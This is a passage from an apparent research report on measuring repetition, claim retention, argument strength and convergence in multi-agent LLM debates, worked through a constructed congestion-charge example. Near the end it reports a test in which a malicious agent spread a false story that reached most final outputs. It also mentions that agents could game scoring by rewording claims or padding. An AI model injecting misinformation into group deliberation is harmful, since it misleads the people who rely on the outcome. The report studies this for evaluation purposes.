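The check did worst on changes of quantity and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". Both are common in policy debates. If A changed "the buses must run first" to "the buses should run first", A would give up a condition that matters to B, but a grader using embeddings would probably record a repetition.

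### How well the methods match human judgment

In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) tested embeddings and an LLM judge on debates between GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The models debated 71 university competition motions in six languages, with eight turns per debate. A smaller model extracted up to four claims from each turn. For each claim, Lai found the highest cosine similarity to any earlier claim, then averaged these values over the turn to get a score called prior-argument similarity.

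Annotators also labelled 200 pairs of claims in English and Chinese on a scale from new to substantively repeated. The rank correlation between their labels and the embedding score was only 0.195, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. An LLM judge did clearly better, at 0.553, but its labels still often differed from the annotators'. Lai attributes part of the problem to similarity measuring shared content, because a rebuttal can have nearly the same content as an earlier claim. Lai found empty restatements, rebuttals and refinements among the most similar pairs.

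The embedding score also depends on language. On a sample of 30 motions, Chinese debates scored 0.047 higher than English ones. After the Chinese debates were machine-translated into English, the gap shrank to 0.009, so most of it came from the language or how the embeddings represent it, rather than from how often the agents repeated their arguments.

Lai recommends using the score to compare groups of debates, not to label individual claims. For a single debate, like the one about the congestion charge, an LLM judge would be better, with a person checking its matches.

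### Repetition in the congestion-charge debate

The debate contains 24 mentions of 12 distinct claims, so its repetition rate is

$$R = \frac{24-12}{24} = 0.50$$

Four of the claims first appear after round one. In round two, B adds that the charge is easier to defend if the money goes to buses. In round three, A claims that a moderate charge would be balanced and that the city should review it after a year, and C claims that the proposal is fair.

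Half of the mentions are restatements, but some of them serve a purpose. In round two, B repeats that the early shift has no way to get to work, because nobody has dealt with this objection. When B agrees to A's compromise in round three, it repeats the proposal without giving a reason. A grader can tell these cases apart by checking whether another agent has already conceded the claim, given a reason against it or changed the proposal to address it. If none of these has happened, restating the claim *presses* an unanswered point.

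Of the 12 restatements, 5 press a claim that nobody has answered and 7 add nothing. The rate of unproductive repetition is therefore 7/24, or 0.29.

Matching by wording would miss B's round-two restatement about the early shift, which shares only the word pair "has no" with B's round-one sentence about the cleaner. The joint position would be much easier to match, because it copies most of A's compromise.

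### Problem drift

Repetition might also make the answer worse. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) studied "problem drift", in which agents gradually move away from the task and their answers deteriorate. In the main experiments, three Llama 3.1 70B agents with different expert roles debated tasks from ten datasets for seven rounds and voted on a solution after each round. In 99% of cases, they first agreed within two rounds, so most of the debate took place after that.

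Their measure, FOCUS, is the change in the answer's score from one round to the next. If $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ is the answer after round $r$, $y$ is the correct or reference answer, and $S$ scores the match between them from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = S(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - S(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y)$$

A debate drifts if these changes add up to a negative number over several rounds. For example, if a translation scores 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5, the changes are −0.2 and −0.1, so the drift is −0.3.

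Between 75% and 89% of debates drifted at some point on tasks that involved writing a summary, paraphrase or translation, compared with 7% to 21% on the other tasks. The high figures may overstate the harm, because Becker and colleagues scored the texts by their similarity to a reference, and the score could fall when agents replaced one good wording with another. On multiple-choice questions, drift usually meant that the agents had abandoned a correct answer.

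Eight human experts then looked for problems in 170 excerpts from drifting debates. Each excerpt contained the round in which the answer got worse and the round before it, and the experts could give it several labels.

| Problem | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | 60 | 35% |
| Low-quality feedback | 45 | 26% |
| Lack of clarity | 43 | 25% |
| Failure to follow the task | 35 | 21% |
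| Knowledge gap | 28 | 16% |
| Logical error | 28 | 16% |
| Low-quality engagement | 25 | 15% |
| Linguistic error | 23 | 14% |
| None of these | 29 | 17% |
| Other | 8 | 5% |

The 35% figure for lack of progress covers circular discussion, inefficiency and unproductive disagreement as well as repetition, so it is not a repetition rate. In one example, agents translating a German sentence kept repeating reasons to replace "statement" with "assertion".

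Becker and colleagues point out that a lack of progress can't lower the score unless the answer also changes. They suggest that agents with nothing left to add start making small, unnecessary changes. This is plausible, but the experts saw only debates that had drifted, so we can't tell whether repetition is more common in those than in debates whose answers stayed good.

FOCUS is what this report calls an outcome measure, taken after every round. It requires the answer $y$, so a grader can't use it to score the congestion-charge debate. Becker and colleagues also tried two methods that don't need an answer key. One used embeddings to measure how similar each round's messages were to the task description, but its scores barely correlated with FOCUS (0.024). The other used an LLM judge to compare the solutions from consecutive rounds. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the judge detected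 57% of the drift, but only 15% of its warnings were correct.

### Repetition under different prompts

Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, measured repetition on questions much closer to the congestion charge. In one scenario, a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative discussed land use in the UK. In the other, a rural teacher, an urban parent and a policy maker discussed education. Each scenario had five questions, such as whether to build public paths on private farmland. They ran each question five times, with ten rounds per run. The agents used three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

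The researchers compared three prompts. The first gave no rules about structure. The second, a light template, required agents to answer the question, cite one or two pieces of evidence and respond to the discussion if necessary. The third, a structured template, required them to list supporting arguments, threats, conflicts and opportunities for cooperation from the discussion before writing at most three sentences.

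They scored each turn on several measures, including:

- **Responsiveness:** 1 if an LLM judge decides that the turn addresses the most recent message, and 0 otherwise.
- **Rebuttal:** 1 if the judge decides that the turn explicitly opposes that message, and 0 otherwise.
- **Evidence use:** 1 if the turn contains key phrases from the documents supplied to the agent, and 0 otherwise.
- **Non-repetition:** 1 minus the similarity between the turn and the same agent's previous turn. The similarity is the larger of their text overlap and cosine similarity, with a penalty for repeated sentence openings.

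| Scenario | Prompt | Responsiveness | Rebuttal | Evidence use | Non-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | no rules | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Land | light | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Land | structured | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Education | no rules | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Education | light | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Education | structured | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

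The structured template produced the least repetition in both scenarios, but also the least rebuttal. Bo and colleagues write that it increased rebuttal, but their figures contradict this. Rebuttal and repetition also rose together in another test on the land questions. When the prompt put more weight on each agent's role, rebuttal rose from 0.28 to 0.45, while non-repetition fell from 0.43 to 0.26. A designer who tried only to reduce repetition could end up with agents that disagree less.

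Access to the earlier discussion also increased repetition. In the land scenario, agents scored 0.43 for non-repetition with access and 0.72 without it. Their responsiveness scores hardly changed. Even agents that received no role, documents or discussion history scored 0.90 for responsiveness. These agents had seen no messages to reply to, so the judge probably gave them credit for writing about the same topic.

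The non-repetition score compares an agent only with its own previous turn, so an agent could copy another agent or alternate between two speeches without lowering its score much. The score also relies on embeddings, so an agent that reversed its position in nearly the same words would appear to repeat itself.

### When the score misleads

Summaries repeat earlier claims by design. If the congestion-charge debate ended with a summary that mentioned all 12 claims once, the repetition rate would rise from 0.50 (12/24) to 0.67 (24/36). The summary would still help a city council that had no time to read the transcript. A grader should therefore score summaries and joint positions separately from the turns in which agents argue.

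Longer debates also tend to score higher on repetition. Adding a fifth round with six restatements and no new claims would raise the repetition rate to 18/30, or 0.60. Length can also inflate Lai's score, which uses a claim's highest similarity to any earlier claim, because adding earlier claims can raise this maximum but never lower it. Lai checked the main results by comparing each claim with a fixed number of earlier ones. Graders can also compare debates round by round.

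Some of the increase in repetition with length may be real. In an experiment with Llama 3 and Gemma 2, *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found the highest final accuracy after a single round. Llama 3 became less accurate in longer debates, mainly because some discussions stalled.

Agents can also lower the score by rewording their claims. This defeats a measure based on word pairs, and it can work against embeddings too. In all 180 of Frias's comparisons between full paraphrases and short reversals, the paraphrase changed the embedding more, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. An agent could therefore get a better score for repeating itself in new words than for contradicting another agent in familiar words.

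An easier way to reduce repetition is to add claims that don't matter. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gives some reason not to treat new material as a sign of quality. Three GPT-5.5 agents judged whether evidence supported a claim, then read one another's arguments and judged it again. The second-round arguments contained little that was new, with a median score of 0.068 on an embedding-based scale where 0 means no new content. Across 3,000 arguments, those with more new material were somewhat less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.207). Ji suggests that agents introduce more new material when a case is difficult.

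When Lai told agents to add a new argument, example or consequence in each turn, similarity to earlier arguments fell by about the same amount in English and Chinese. But an LLM judge's ratings of engagement and final argument quality rose significantly only in English.

### Counting new claims only when they are relevant

A grader could give credit for a new claim only if it addresses a crux. Let $C$ be the set of claim mentions after round one. The proposed measure, relevant novelty, is

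$$N = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathbf{1}[c \text{ is new and addresses a crux}]$$

Dividing by all later mentions, not just the relevant ones, prevents a debate from getting a perfect score for one good point followed by three rounds of digressions.

The congestion-charge debate has 16 mentions after round one. Four are new, but only B's claim about spending the money on buses addresses the factual crux, so relevant novelty is 1/16, or 0.06. If the grader also counts "balanced" and "fair" as addressing the value crux, relevant novelty rises to 3/16, or 0.19.

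Two changes to the transcript show how the measure works. In the first, the agents replace all seven unproductive restatements with new but irrelevant claims, such as ones about the colour of the cameras. In the second, they replace only one restatement with the relevant claim that the city could lease buses and start an early service a month before the charge begins.

| Version of the debate | Repetition rate | Unproductive repetition | New claims after round one | Relevant novelty (factual crux) |
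|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Seven irrelevant claims added | 0.21 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| One relevant claim added | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The irrelevant claims greatly improve the first three scores but leave relevant novelty unchanged. The proposal to lease buses doubles relevant novelty but changes the repetition rate only slightly. Rewording old claims would not raise relevant novelty if the judge recognised the paraphrases.

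Evaluators should report relevant novelty alongside unproductive repetition, because B gets no novelty credit for pressing the unanswered point about the early shift. The novelty score also depends on the list of cruxes and on how well the judge matches claims. A false claim can be new and relevant, so the grader would still need to check whether the city could lease the buses in time.

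## Measuring which claims survive the debate

Relevant novelty measures what agents add to a debate after round one, but agents can also drop claims they started with. For example, someone who reads only the joint position on the congestion charge would not learn that workers on the early shift have no bus to take. Claim retention is the share of the claims present at the start that a grader can still find at the end.

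A grader can calculate retention for the whole system or for one agent. Let $O_i$ be the set of claims that agent $i$ makes in round one, and let $F_i$ be the set of round-one claims, from any agent, that appear in agent $i$'s final text. If $O$ and $F$ combine these sets across all agents, then

$$\text{Retention}_{\text{system}} = \frac{|O \cap F|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{Retention}_i = \frac{|O_i \cap F_i|}{|O_i|}$$

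If A stops mentioning its claim about traffic but B still mentions it, A's retention falls and the system's stays the same.

Both scores depend on how the grader divides the text into claims. B's sentence about the cleaner could count as one claim about the bus, or as two claims, one about the bus and one about her wage. Splitting a claim that later disappears lowers the score, even though the agents dropped no additional content.

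### Four fates of a claim

A claim can be missing from the final text for a good reason, so a grader needs to record what happened to it. A claim counts as *kept* if the final text states it in any wording, and as *merged* if a broader statement in the final text covers it. It counts as *refuted* if another agent gave a reason against it that nobody answered. If none of these applies, the agents have silently *dropped* the claim.

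The agents begin their joint position on the congestion charge by supporting a moderate charge with a review after one year. They then write that the charge would reduce peak traffic, that shops would lose customers who come by car, and that the cameras would cost money to run.

| Agent | Claim in round one | Critical | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The charge would reduce peak traffic in the centre. | yes | kept |
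| A | Emptier streets would make buses more punctual. | no | dropped |
| A | The revenue could pay for more frequent buses. | yes | refuted |
| B | The charge would take a larger share of income from low-paid drivers. | yes | dropped |
| B | The outer districts have no bus early enough for the first shift. | yes | dropped |
| B | Shops in the centre would lose customers who come by car. | no | kept |
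| C | The effect on traffic depends on how high the charge is. | no | merged |
| C | The cameras that enforce the charge cost money to run. | no | kept |

The word "moderate" in the joint position only loosely covers C's claim about the level of the charge. A's claim about the revenue counts as refuted because C argued in round one that the cost of the cameras might leave no money for buses, and A repeated the claim in round two without answering C.

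The agents kept 3 of the 8 claims, so raw retention is 3/8, or 0.375. A more lenient rule counts the merged claim as kept and excludes the refuted one from the total, on the grounds that agents should be free to abandon refuted claims. Retention is then 4/7, or 0.57. Of the 4 critical claims, the agents kept 1, refuted 1 and dropped 2, so raw critical retention is 1/4, or 0.25. Excluding the refuted claim raises it to 1/3, or 0.33.

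The joint position dropped both critical claims made by B, who had opposed the charge. The agent-level scores don't show this, because A and B each kept one of their three claims, so both score 1/3. But A kept a critical claim, about traffic, while B kept only its minor claim about shops. On critical claims alone, A scores 1/2 and B scores 0/2. Reporting critical retention for each side would show a city council that the joint position leaves out the main case against the charge.

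The refuted claim is the hardest to label. C pointed out that cameras cost money but gave no figures, and there might still be enough left over for buses. If the grader decides that this reason was too weak to refute A's claim, the claim counts as dropped, and the generous score falls from 4/7 to 4/8. Leaving refuted claims out therefore gives a system some credit for poor refutations, so a grader should publish the reason that supposedly refuted each claim.

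### Silence in competitive debate

In American policy debate, judges usually treat an argument as conceded if the other team doesn't answer it, but they also expect the team that made it to bring it up again in later speeches. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues built a similar rule into their policy tool.

Under this convention, B would have a strong case after round two, because it has just repeated that the early shift has no way to get to work and nobody has disputed it. In the actual debate, A doesn't answer the point, B stops raising it, and it disappears from the joint position. A debater facing a judge has to answer a strong objection, but an agent negotiating a joint text may do better to ignore the objection until the other side drops it.

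Grading by this convention encourages teams to make many quick arguments in the hope that their opponents will miss one, and a language model can produce arguments faster than any student. An unanswered claim may also be false, or too trivial to deserve an answer. A weaker rule would work better for contested questions. The grader would treat an unanswered critical claim as open and expect the agents to mention it in their conclusion.

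### How DelibTrace follows facts through a discussion

Wan and colleagues measured retention on a much larger scale with DelibTrace, a framework that follows individual facts through a discussion. They used 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. The dilemmas came from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers chose ones that human annotators disagreed about. GPT-5 picked the news stories, selecting those likely to cause controversy, and wrote a yes-or-no question about each.

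GPT-5 split each background text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information. It then merged overlapping facts and removed minor ones, leaving an average of 11.8 facts per dilemma and 15.8 per news story. Finally, it labelled about 64% of the facts in the dilemmas and 52% of those in the news stories as critical, using much the same definition as for critical claims.

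GPT-5 also grouped the facts into four perspectives, which could overlap. Each agent received one perspective and a starting answer of yes or no, then wrote an opening post that had to mention every fact in its perspective. For three more rounds, the agents read one another's posts and updated their own. The researchers tried three topologies, or patterns of who reads whom. In the fully connected topology, every agent read every other agent's posts. In the chain, agents read only their immediate neighbours' posts, and in the binary tree, they read only posts from the agents directly above and below them.

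After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts each post still expressed. At the start, the agents together mentioned at least 99.8% of the critical facts. The table gives the percentage that at least one agent still mentioned after round three.

| Model | Ethics, fully connected | Ethics, tree | Ethics, chain | News, fully connected | News, tree | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
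| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

Wan and colleagues give the range of losses as 21.7 to 72.4 percentage points, although GPT-4.1 lost 72.7 points on the news stories in the chain topology. The choice of model affected losses far more than the topology did. GPT-4.1 lost the most and is the oldest of the three models, so its results may have little bearing on current models. But even Qwen 3.5 Flash lost more than a fifth of the critical facts in every setting.

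### Why the facts disappeared

Agents would lose some content even if they never read one another's posts, because models tend to leave things out when they rewrite a text several times. To measure this, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts for three rounds without seeing anyone else's. On the news stories, the agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in the fully connected discussion. Interaction therefore made the loss much worse, at least for this model.

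The researchers suggest that agents lose evidence as they respond to one another, summarise and move towards agreement, but lack of space could explain much of the loss. The prompt asked for "one coherent paragraph" in each round. An agent in a discussion has to fit both its own facts and its replies to the others into that paragraph, while an agent working alone needs room only for its facts. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly. When Wan and colleagues asked the three models to describe 100 news articles, it averaged 86.6 words, compared with 133.3 for Qwen and 145.7 for Gemini.

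The prompts also made losses hard to reverse. After the opening post, each agent received its own previous post and those of the agents it could read, but not its original list of facts. Once every agent had left a fact out, later prompts no longer contained it. In the congestion-charge debate, each agent sees everything written before its turn, so B could have returned to the early shift at any point. A system that gives agents the full transcript might therefore lose fewer facts, and comparing the two designs would be a useful test.

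DelibTrace does not separate the four fates. The judge was instructed to accept paraphrases but reject facts that a post only partly supported, so a fact that agents had merged into a broader statement would often count as lost. C's claim about the level of the charge would count as lost under this rule. Refutation matters less in DelibTrace because the facts came from the background texts and agents had little reason to dispute them.

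### How reliable the labels are

Three human annotators checked samples of the material. Their judgments matched a post's intended stance 98.0% of the time and its intended facts 90.0% of the time. Agreement among the annotators was 0.947 for stances and 0.789 for facts, although Wan and colleagues don't name the statistic they used.

The results for critical facts were weaker. Annotators saw two facts about an issue and chose which was critical for discussing it. Their choices matched GPT-5's labels 76.7% of the time, and their agreement with one another was only 0.541. If each pair contained one critical and one non-critical fact, guessing would have matched the labels half the time.

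Part of the disagreement may be inherent in contested questions. Someone who cares most about traffic and someone who cares most about low-paid workers will disagree about which facts could change the verdict on a congestion charge. A grader could ask people from each side to label the claims, and count a claim as critical if either side labels it so. B's claims about low-paid workers would then still count as critical even if most labellers thought that only traffic mattered.

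The overall finding does not depend much on the criticality labels, because agents lost an even larger share of all facts than of critical ones. With fully connected GPT-4.1 agents, only 20.4% of all news facts remained after round three. The labels matter more when a grader is checking whether a particular debate lost anything important.

### A formula that can punish learning

DelibTrace measures retention with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

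$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

At the system level, this measure is simply the share of facts that survive. The judge compares each post with the complete list of facts, and the agents' perspectives together already cover that list, so the final posts cannot add to the denominator.

The agent-level score compares an agent's post only with the facts that agent started with, so facts it learns from other agents increase the denominator but not the numerator. An agent that keeps all 4 of its facts and adopts 4 from its peers scores 4/8, or 0.5, the same as an agent that forgets 2 of its 4 facts and learns nothing.

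The paper's worked example shows a small effect of this kind. A Reddit user asks whether it would be wrong to let a boyfriend miss their holiday by not reminding him again to renew his passport. One agent started with six facts about the case. After round two, its post contained two of them and one fact from another agent. The agent had kept 2/6 of its facts (33.3%), but the Jaccard index is 2/7 (28.6%).

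The effect can be much larger when agents share more. If they shared information perfectly, every agent would finish with every fact. The average agent in the news discussions started with 3.8 of the 8.2 critical facts, so it would then score only about 3.8/8.2, or 0.46. Fully connected Qwen agents scored 0.453 after round one, when the system as a whole still had 92.4% of the critical facts. A reader couldn't tell from the agent-level score alone whether these agents had learned nearly everything or forgotten half of what they knew.

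Pooling cannot explain the lowest scores, such as 0.118 for GPT-4.1 agents in the news chain, so many agents did lose their own facts. But Wan and colleagues report agent-level losses of 60.5 to 84.8 points, which combine forgetting with learning and so don't measure the share of facts lost.

The congestion-charge debate has the same problem. Measured by simple share, the three agents' retention scores are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2, an average of 0.39. Their Jaccard scores are lower, at 1/5, 1/5 and 1/4, an average of 0.22, because the joint position also contains the other agents' claims. A grader can avoid this by using the simple share and separately reporting how many claims each agent adopted from others.

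### Whether the loss does any harm

A shorter list of facts could still give a fair picture of an issue. To test this, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the surviving facts with the full set and judge whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader. After round three, GPT-5 judged the facts that at least one agent still mentioned to be misleading in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. It judged the facts that all agents still mentioned to be misleading in about 90% or more of cases.

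The number of facts lost explains only part of this. The correlation between the share of facts retained and whether the result was misleading was −0.259 for the dilemmas and −0.305 for the news stories. Losing one qualification may distort an issue more than losing several background details. The surviving facts were also more abstract, averaging 2.73 on a scale from 1 (very specific) to 5 (very general), compared with 2.33 for the lost ones. In the congestion-charge debate, the joint position keeps the general claim that traffic would fall but loses the specific one about the early bus.

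Wan and colleagues also looked for an effect on verdicts, using a sample of dilemmas on which humans agreed and a single model gave the expected answer when it had the full background. After a discussion, the majority of agents gave the wrong answer in 19.2% of these cases. This is weak evidence that lost facts caused the errors. The sample excluded cases that the single model had got wrong, some of which discussion might have corrected, so any change in the verdict could only make the result worse. The agents had also received starting answers and may have kept some of them.

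### Attempts to keep more facts

Wan and colleagues tried two simple remedies, one of which was to change the agents' personas. A "stubborn" prompt preserved more disagreement between the agents' stances than the default or "open-minded" prompt, but neither persona much changed how many facts survived. An agent can therefore keep its position while losing the reasons for it from its argument. A grader who saw B finish at −2 could not assume that B's argument still included the early shift.

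The other remedy was to mix models. On the news stories, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT models. Wan and colleagues conclude that diversity slows the loss. However, the groups that used only Gemini or only Qwen kept more, between 61.9% and 71.5%. The mixed group's result is only slightly above the average for the three single-model groups, which is 53% to 56% depending on the topology. Most of the improvement may come from replacing some GPT agents with models that lose fewer facts.

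In a further test, one agent received a false story and argued for it. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, even though the other agents together had the facts needed to refute it. A retention score would not register this directly, because it counts only claims that were present and on the list at the start. The researchers report that critical retention was 19.3% with the malicious agent and 46.5% without it. However, the 46.5% matches their result for the ethical dilemmas, while this test used news stories, for which the corresponding result was 32.2%. The malicious agent therefore probably reduced retention by less than their comparison suggests.

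They propose stronger remedies for future work, such as a shared ledger of evidence or a check for missing facts before the agents reach a consensus. In the congestion-charge debate, a ledger would have listed B's claim about the early bus as unanswered when A proposed its compromise.

### Ranking claims by whether anyone answers attacks on them

Criticality labels identify claims that matter to the question, but don't record how well a claim stood up to criticism. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. It treats a debate as a network of arguments that attack one another. An argument is *structurally sufficient* if every argument that attacks it is itself under attack. An argument that nobody attacks is sufficient by default, which closely resembles the convention in competitive debate that an unanswered argument stands.

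In the congestion-charge debate, A's claim about the revenue is not sufficient, because C's point about the cameras attacks it and nobody attacks C's point. B's claims about low-paid drivers and the early bus are sufficient, because no agent attacks them, but neither appears in the joint position.

GRASP turns this yes-or-no test into a score. Each attack has a strength from 0 to 1, and an argument defends another by attacking its attackers. Let $a_j$ be the total strength of the attacks on argument $j$, with each attack multiplied by the attacker's own score, and let $d_j$ be the same total for the defences of $j$. Every argument starts with a score of 1, and the method repeatedly updates the scores until they settle at values that satisfy

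$$s_j = \frac{1 + \beta\, d_j}{1 + \alpha\, a_j}$$

Attacks lower an argument's score by increasing the denominator, and defences raise it by increasing the numerator. Misra and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.6 in their main experiments.

Suppose C's point about the cameras attacks A's claim about the revenue with a strength of 0.6. C's point has a score of 1, so A's claim scores 1/(1 + 0.6), or 0.625. Now suppose A replies that the charge would bring in far more than the cameras cost, and that this reply attacks C's point with a strength of 0.8. The score of C's point falls to 1/1.8, or 0.56. The reply also defends A's claim with a strength of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, so the claim now scores

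$$\frac{1 + 0.6 \times 0.48}{1 + 0.6 \times 0.56} \approx 0.96$$

A's claim has almost recovered, and a grader would have a reason to expect it in the joint position.

The main evidence for GRASP is that LLM judges agree more when they use it. Misra and colleagues gave six models 300 machine-generated sets of arguments on 50 motions. When the models ranked the arguments directly, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.34 for arguments written independently and 0.31 for arguments from debates. When each model scored how strongly every argument attacked every other, and GRASP calculated the ranking from those scores, the correlation was about 0.62 in both cases. Explaining structural sufficiency to the models and then having them rank directly did not produce this improvement. One argument for requiring police to have warrants before searches ranked between 5th and 20th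 out of 20 in the direct rankings, but 1st or 2nd in all six GRASP rankings.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that the ranking is right. In a check on human-written debates, the models gave published counterarguments an average attack strength of 0.756 against the point they answered, compared with 0.382 for other arguments. But the published counterargument was the strongest attacker only 23.1% of the time. GRASP scores also did not correlate with how convincing people found the arguments. Misra and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure how well an argument withstands attack separately from how persuasive it is. But they acknowledge that they have little human evidence that the scores measure how well arguments withstand attack.

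GRASP needs some changes before a grader can use it to find claims that the agents left unanswered. In the experiments, the models scored every pair of arguments, even when neither argument replied to the other, so the network may contain attacks that no agent made. The grader should include only actual replies from the transcript. Every claim that nobody attacks would then score 1, so A's minor claim about punctual buses would get the same score as B's claim about the early shift. The grader would still need the criticality labels to tell them apart.

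### Viewpoints that no agent raised

Claim retention and GRASP miss whatever the agents never mentioned, as does a list of cruxes drawn only from the debate. For example, the agents might never mention people just outside the charging zone, whose streets might fill with diverted traffic. A grader can look for such gaps by comparing the final text with a list of viewpoints from outside the debate.

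Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built lists of this kind for 2,941 debatable questions in *DEBATEQA*. They searched websites they considered trustworthy, used GPT-4 to extract different points of view and expand each into a short answer, and had three people check the results. The final dataset has 10,873 of these partial answers, about 3.7 per question.

Their measure, Perspective Diversity, is based on perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. For a reference viewpoint $V$ of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), $v_1$ to $v_N$, and a final answer $A$,

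$$\text{PPL}(V \mid A) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(v_t \mid A, v_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives each token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. An answer that discusses a viewpoint should make that viewpoint easier to predict. The published formula adds up the perplexities of all the viewpoints for a question. Perplexity is never below 1, so the reported scores are too low to be sums and are presumably averages. Either way, a lower score means better coverage.

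Xu and colleagues compared the measure with human rankings of 500 answers. The rank correlation was 0.825, compared with 0.398 when GPT-4o counted the viewpoints in each answer. The correlation was high partly because the human judges were instructed to favour answers that covered many angles with specific evidence. The result supports using the measure to assess coverage, but not general quality.

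An outside list also has gaps. Xu and colleagues found that between 3% and 9% of the answers they checked, depending on the model, contained an important viewpoint missing from the list. They also warn that relying on established websites may leave out marginalised and non-Western views. For example, a cleaner who starts work at five in the morning is less likely than a transport department to have published her opinion on a government website. As with cruxes, interviews with the people affected could fill some of these gaps.

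Coverage also differs from retention because it counts viewpoints that the agents examined and refuted, as long as the final text describes them. This can be useful, because readers may want to know why the agents rejected a common argument. But Xu and colleagues point out that an answer could score well by listing many views on climate change, and so lead readers to think they are all equally valid.

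### Discarding claims and listing them all

A strong objection to rewarding retention at all is that the agents have to leave things out. A council asks for a recommendation because it doesn't have time to read everything. Wan and colleagues accept this, and leave the problem of distinguishing useful compression from harmful loss to future research. A perfect score would be a bad target if it required the joint position to include minor points, such as the buses being punctual.

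The objection is much weaker for critical claims, since by definition leaving one out could change how someone judges the question. A grader can test this by showing one group of readers the joint position as it stands and another group the same position with the claim about the early bus added. If the second group is less willing to support the charge, the omission mattered. LLM judges could do this more cheaply, with an irrelevant added claim as a control, but they might react differently from residents.

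The fairest approach is to score everything that the system presents to its user as the result. A system could produce a short recommendation and attach a list of unresolved objections. Scoring only the recommendation would penalise the system for keeping it short, while scoring the whole transcript would credit claims that the council will probably never read.

The opposite risk is that a system keeps every claim. If the agents attached all eight opening claims to their joint position, raw retention would rise from 3/8 to 8/8 without any further reasoning. Copying the claims into every turn would have the same effect. Longer answers also help with coverage. The models Xu and colleagues tested generally scored better when they wrote more, and GPT-4o's lead over two other models shrank when all three had to write similar amounts. Comparing systems under the same word limit would remove most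 of this advantage.

A word limit doesn't stop agents from mentioning a claim and then ignoring it. The grader could count a critical claim only if the agents state in the final text whether they accepted it, rejected it for a stated reason or left it unresolved. A bare list of claims would then score zero. The joint position on the congestion charge could meet this standard for the early shift if it included a sentence such as "We have not settled how early-shift workers would travel before new buses start." This would raise critical retention from 1/4 to 2/4 and show the council what it still needs to find out. Agents could abuse this rule by calling every claim unresolved, so the grader should also report how many claims they left open.

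## Measuring how positions converge

B's objection about the early shift disappears from the congestion-charge debate in round three, when B's stance jumps from −1 to +1. A grader who sees only the final stances, with three agents at +1, can't tell when or why they moved. The convergence trajectory, which tracks agreement and disagreement from round to round, at least shows when they moved. Most of the movement came in a single round, right after A offered a compromise.

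The path matters more than the end point because very different debates can end in the same place. Agents may reach +1 by answering one another's objections, or by all accepting a middle position as soon as someone suggests it. A debate can also make progress without ending in agreement. In the gradual variant below, also constructed, A and B move towards each other one step at a time and still differ at the end.

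| Round | Original debate (A, B, C) | Spread | Gradual variant (A, B, C) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2, −2, 0 | 1.63 | +2, −2, 0 | 1.63 |
| 2 | +2, −1, 0 | 1.25 | +2, −1, 0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | +1, +1, +1 | 0 | +1, −1, 0 | 0.82 |
| 4 | +1, +1, +1 | 0 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.47 |

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the stances lie from their average. In round one, the average is 0 and the squared distances from it are 4, 4 and 0, so the spread is the square root of their mean, 1.63.

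### Stance entropy

Wan and colleagues, who followed facts through discussions with DelibTrace, also measured how much the agents still disagreed. Their measure, stance entropy, applies the entropy used in value of information to the agents' stances. If $p_j(\theta)$ is the share of agents that take stance $\theta$ after round $j$, then

$$H_j = -\sum_{\theta} p_j(\theta)\log p_j(\theta)$$

The agents answered yes or no, so entropy ranges from 0 bits when they all agree to 1 bit when they split evenly. In groups of GPT-4.1 agents, entropy fell steadily from round to round while the agents also lost critical facts.

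Wan and colleagues had assigned the starting answers, so some agents may have drifted back to the answer their model would have given anyway, and the fall is not proof that they persuaded one another. To check, the researchers also asked each model the questions directly. The majority stance after a discussion matched the model's direct answer in 58.7% to 75.6% of cases, depending on the model, the topic and whose messages each agent could read. Unrelated answers would match about half the time if yes and no were equally common, so the pull towards the model's own answer looks real but moderate. If A, B and C all ran on a model that favours moderate charges, they might end at +1 whatever they said to one another.

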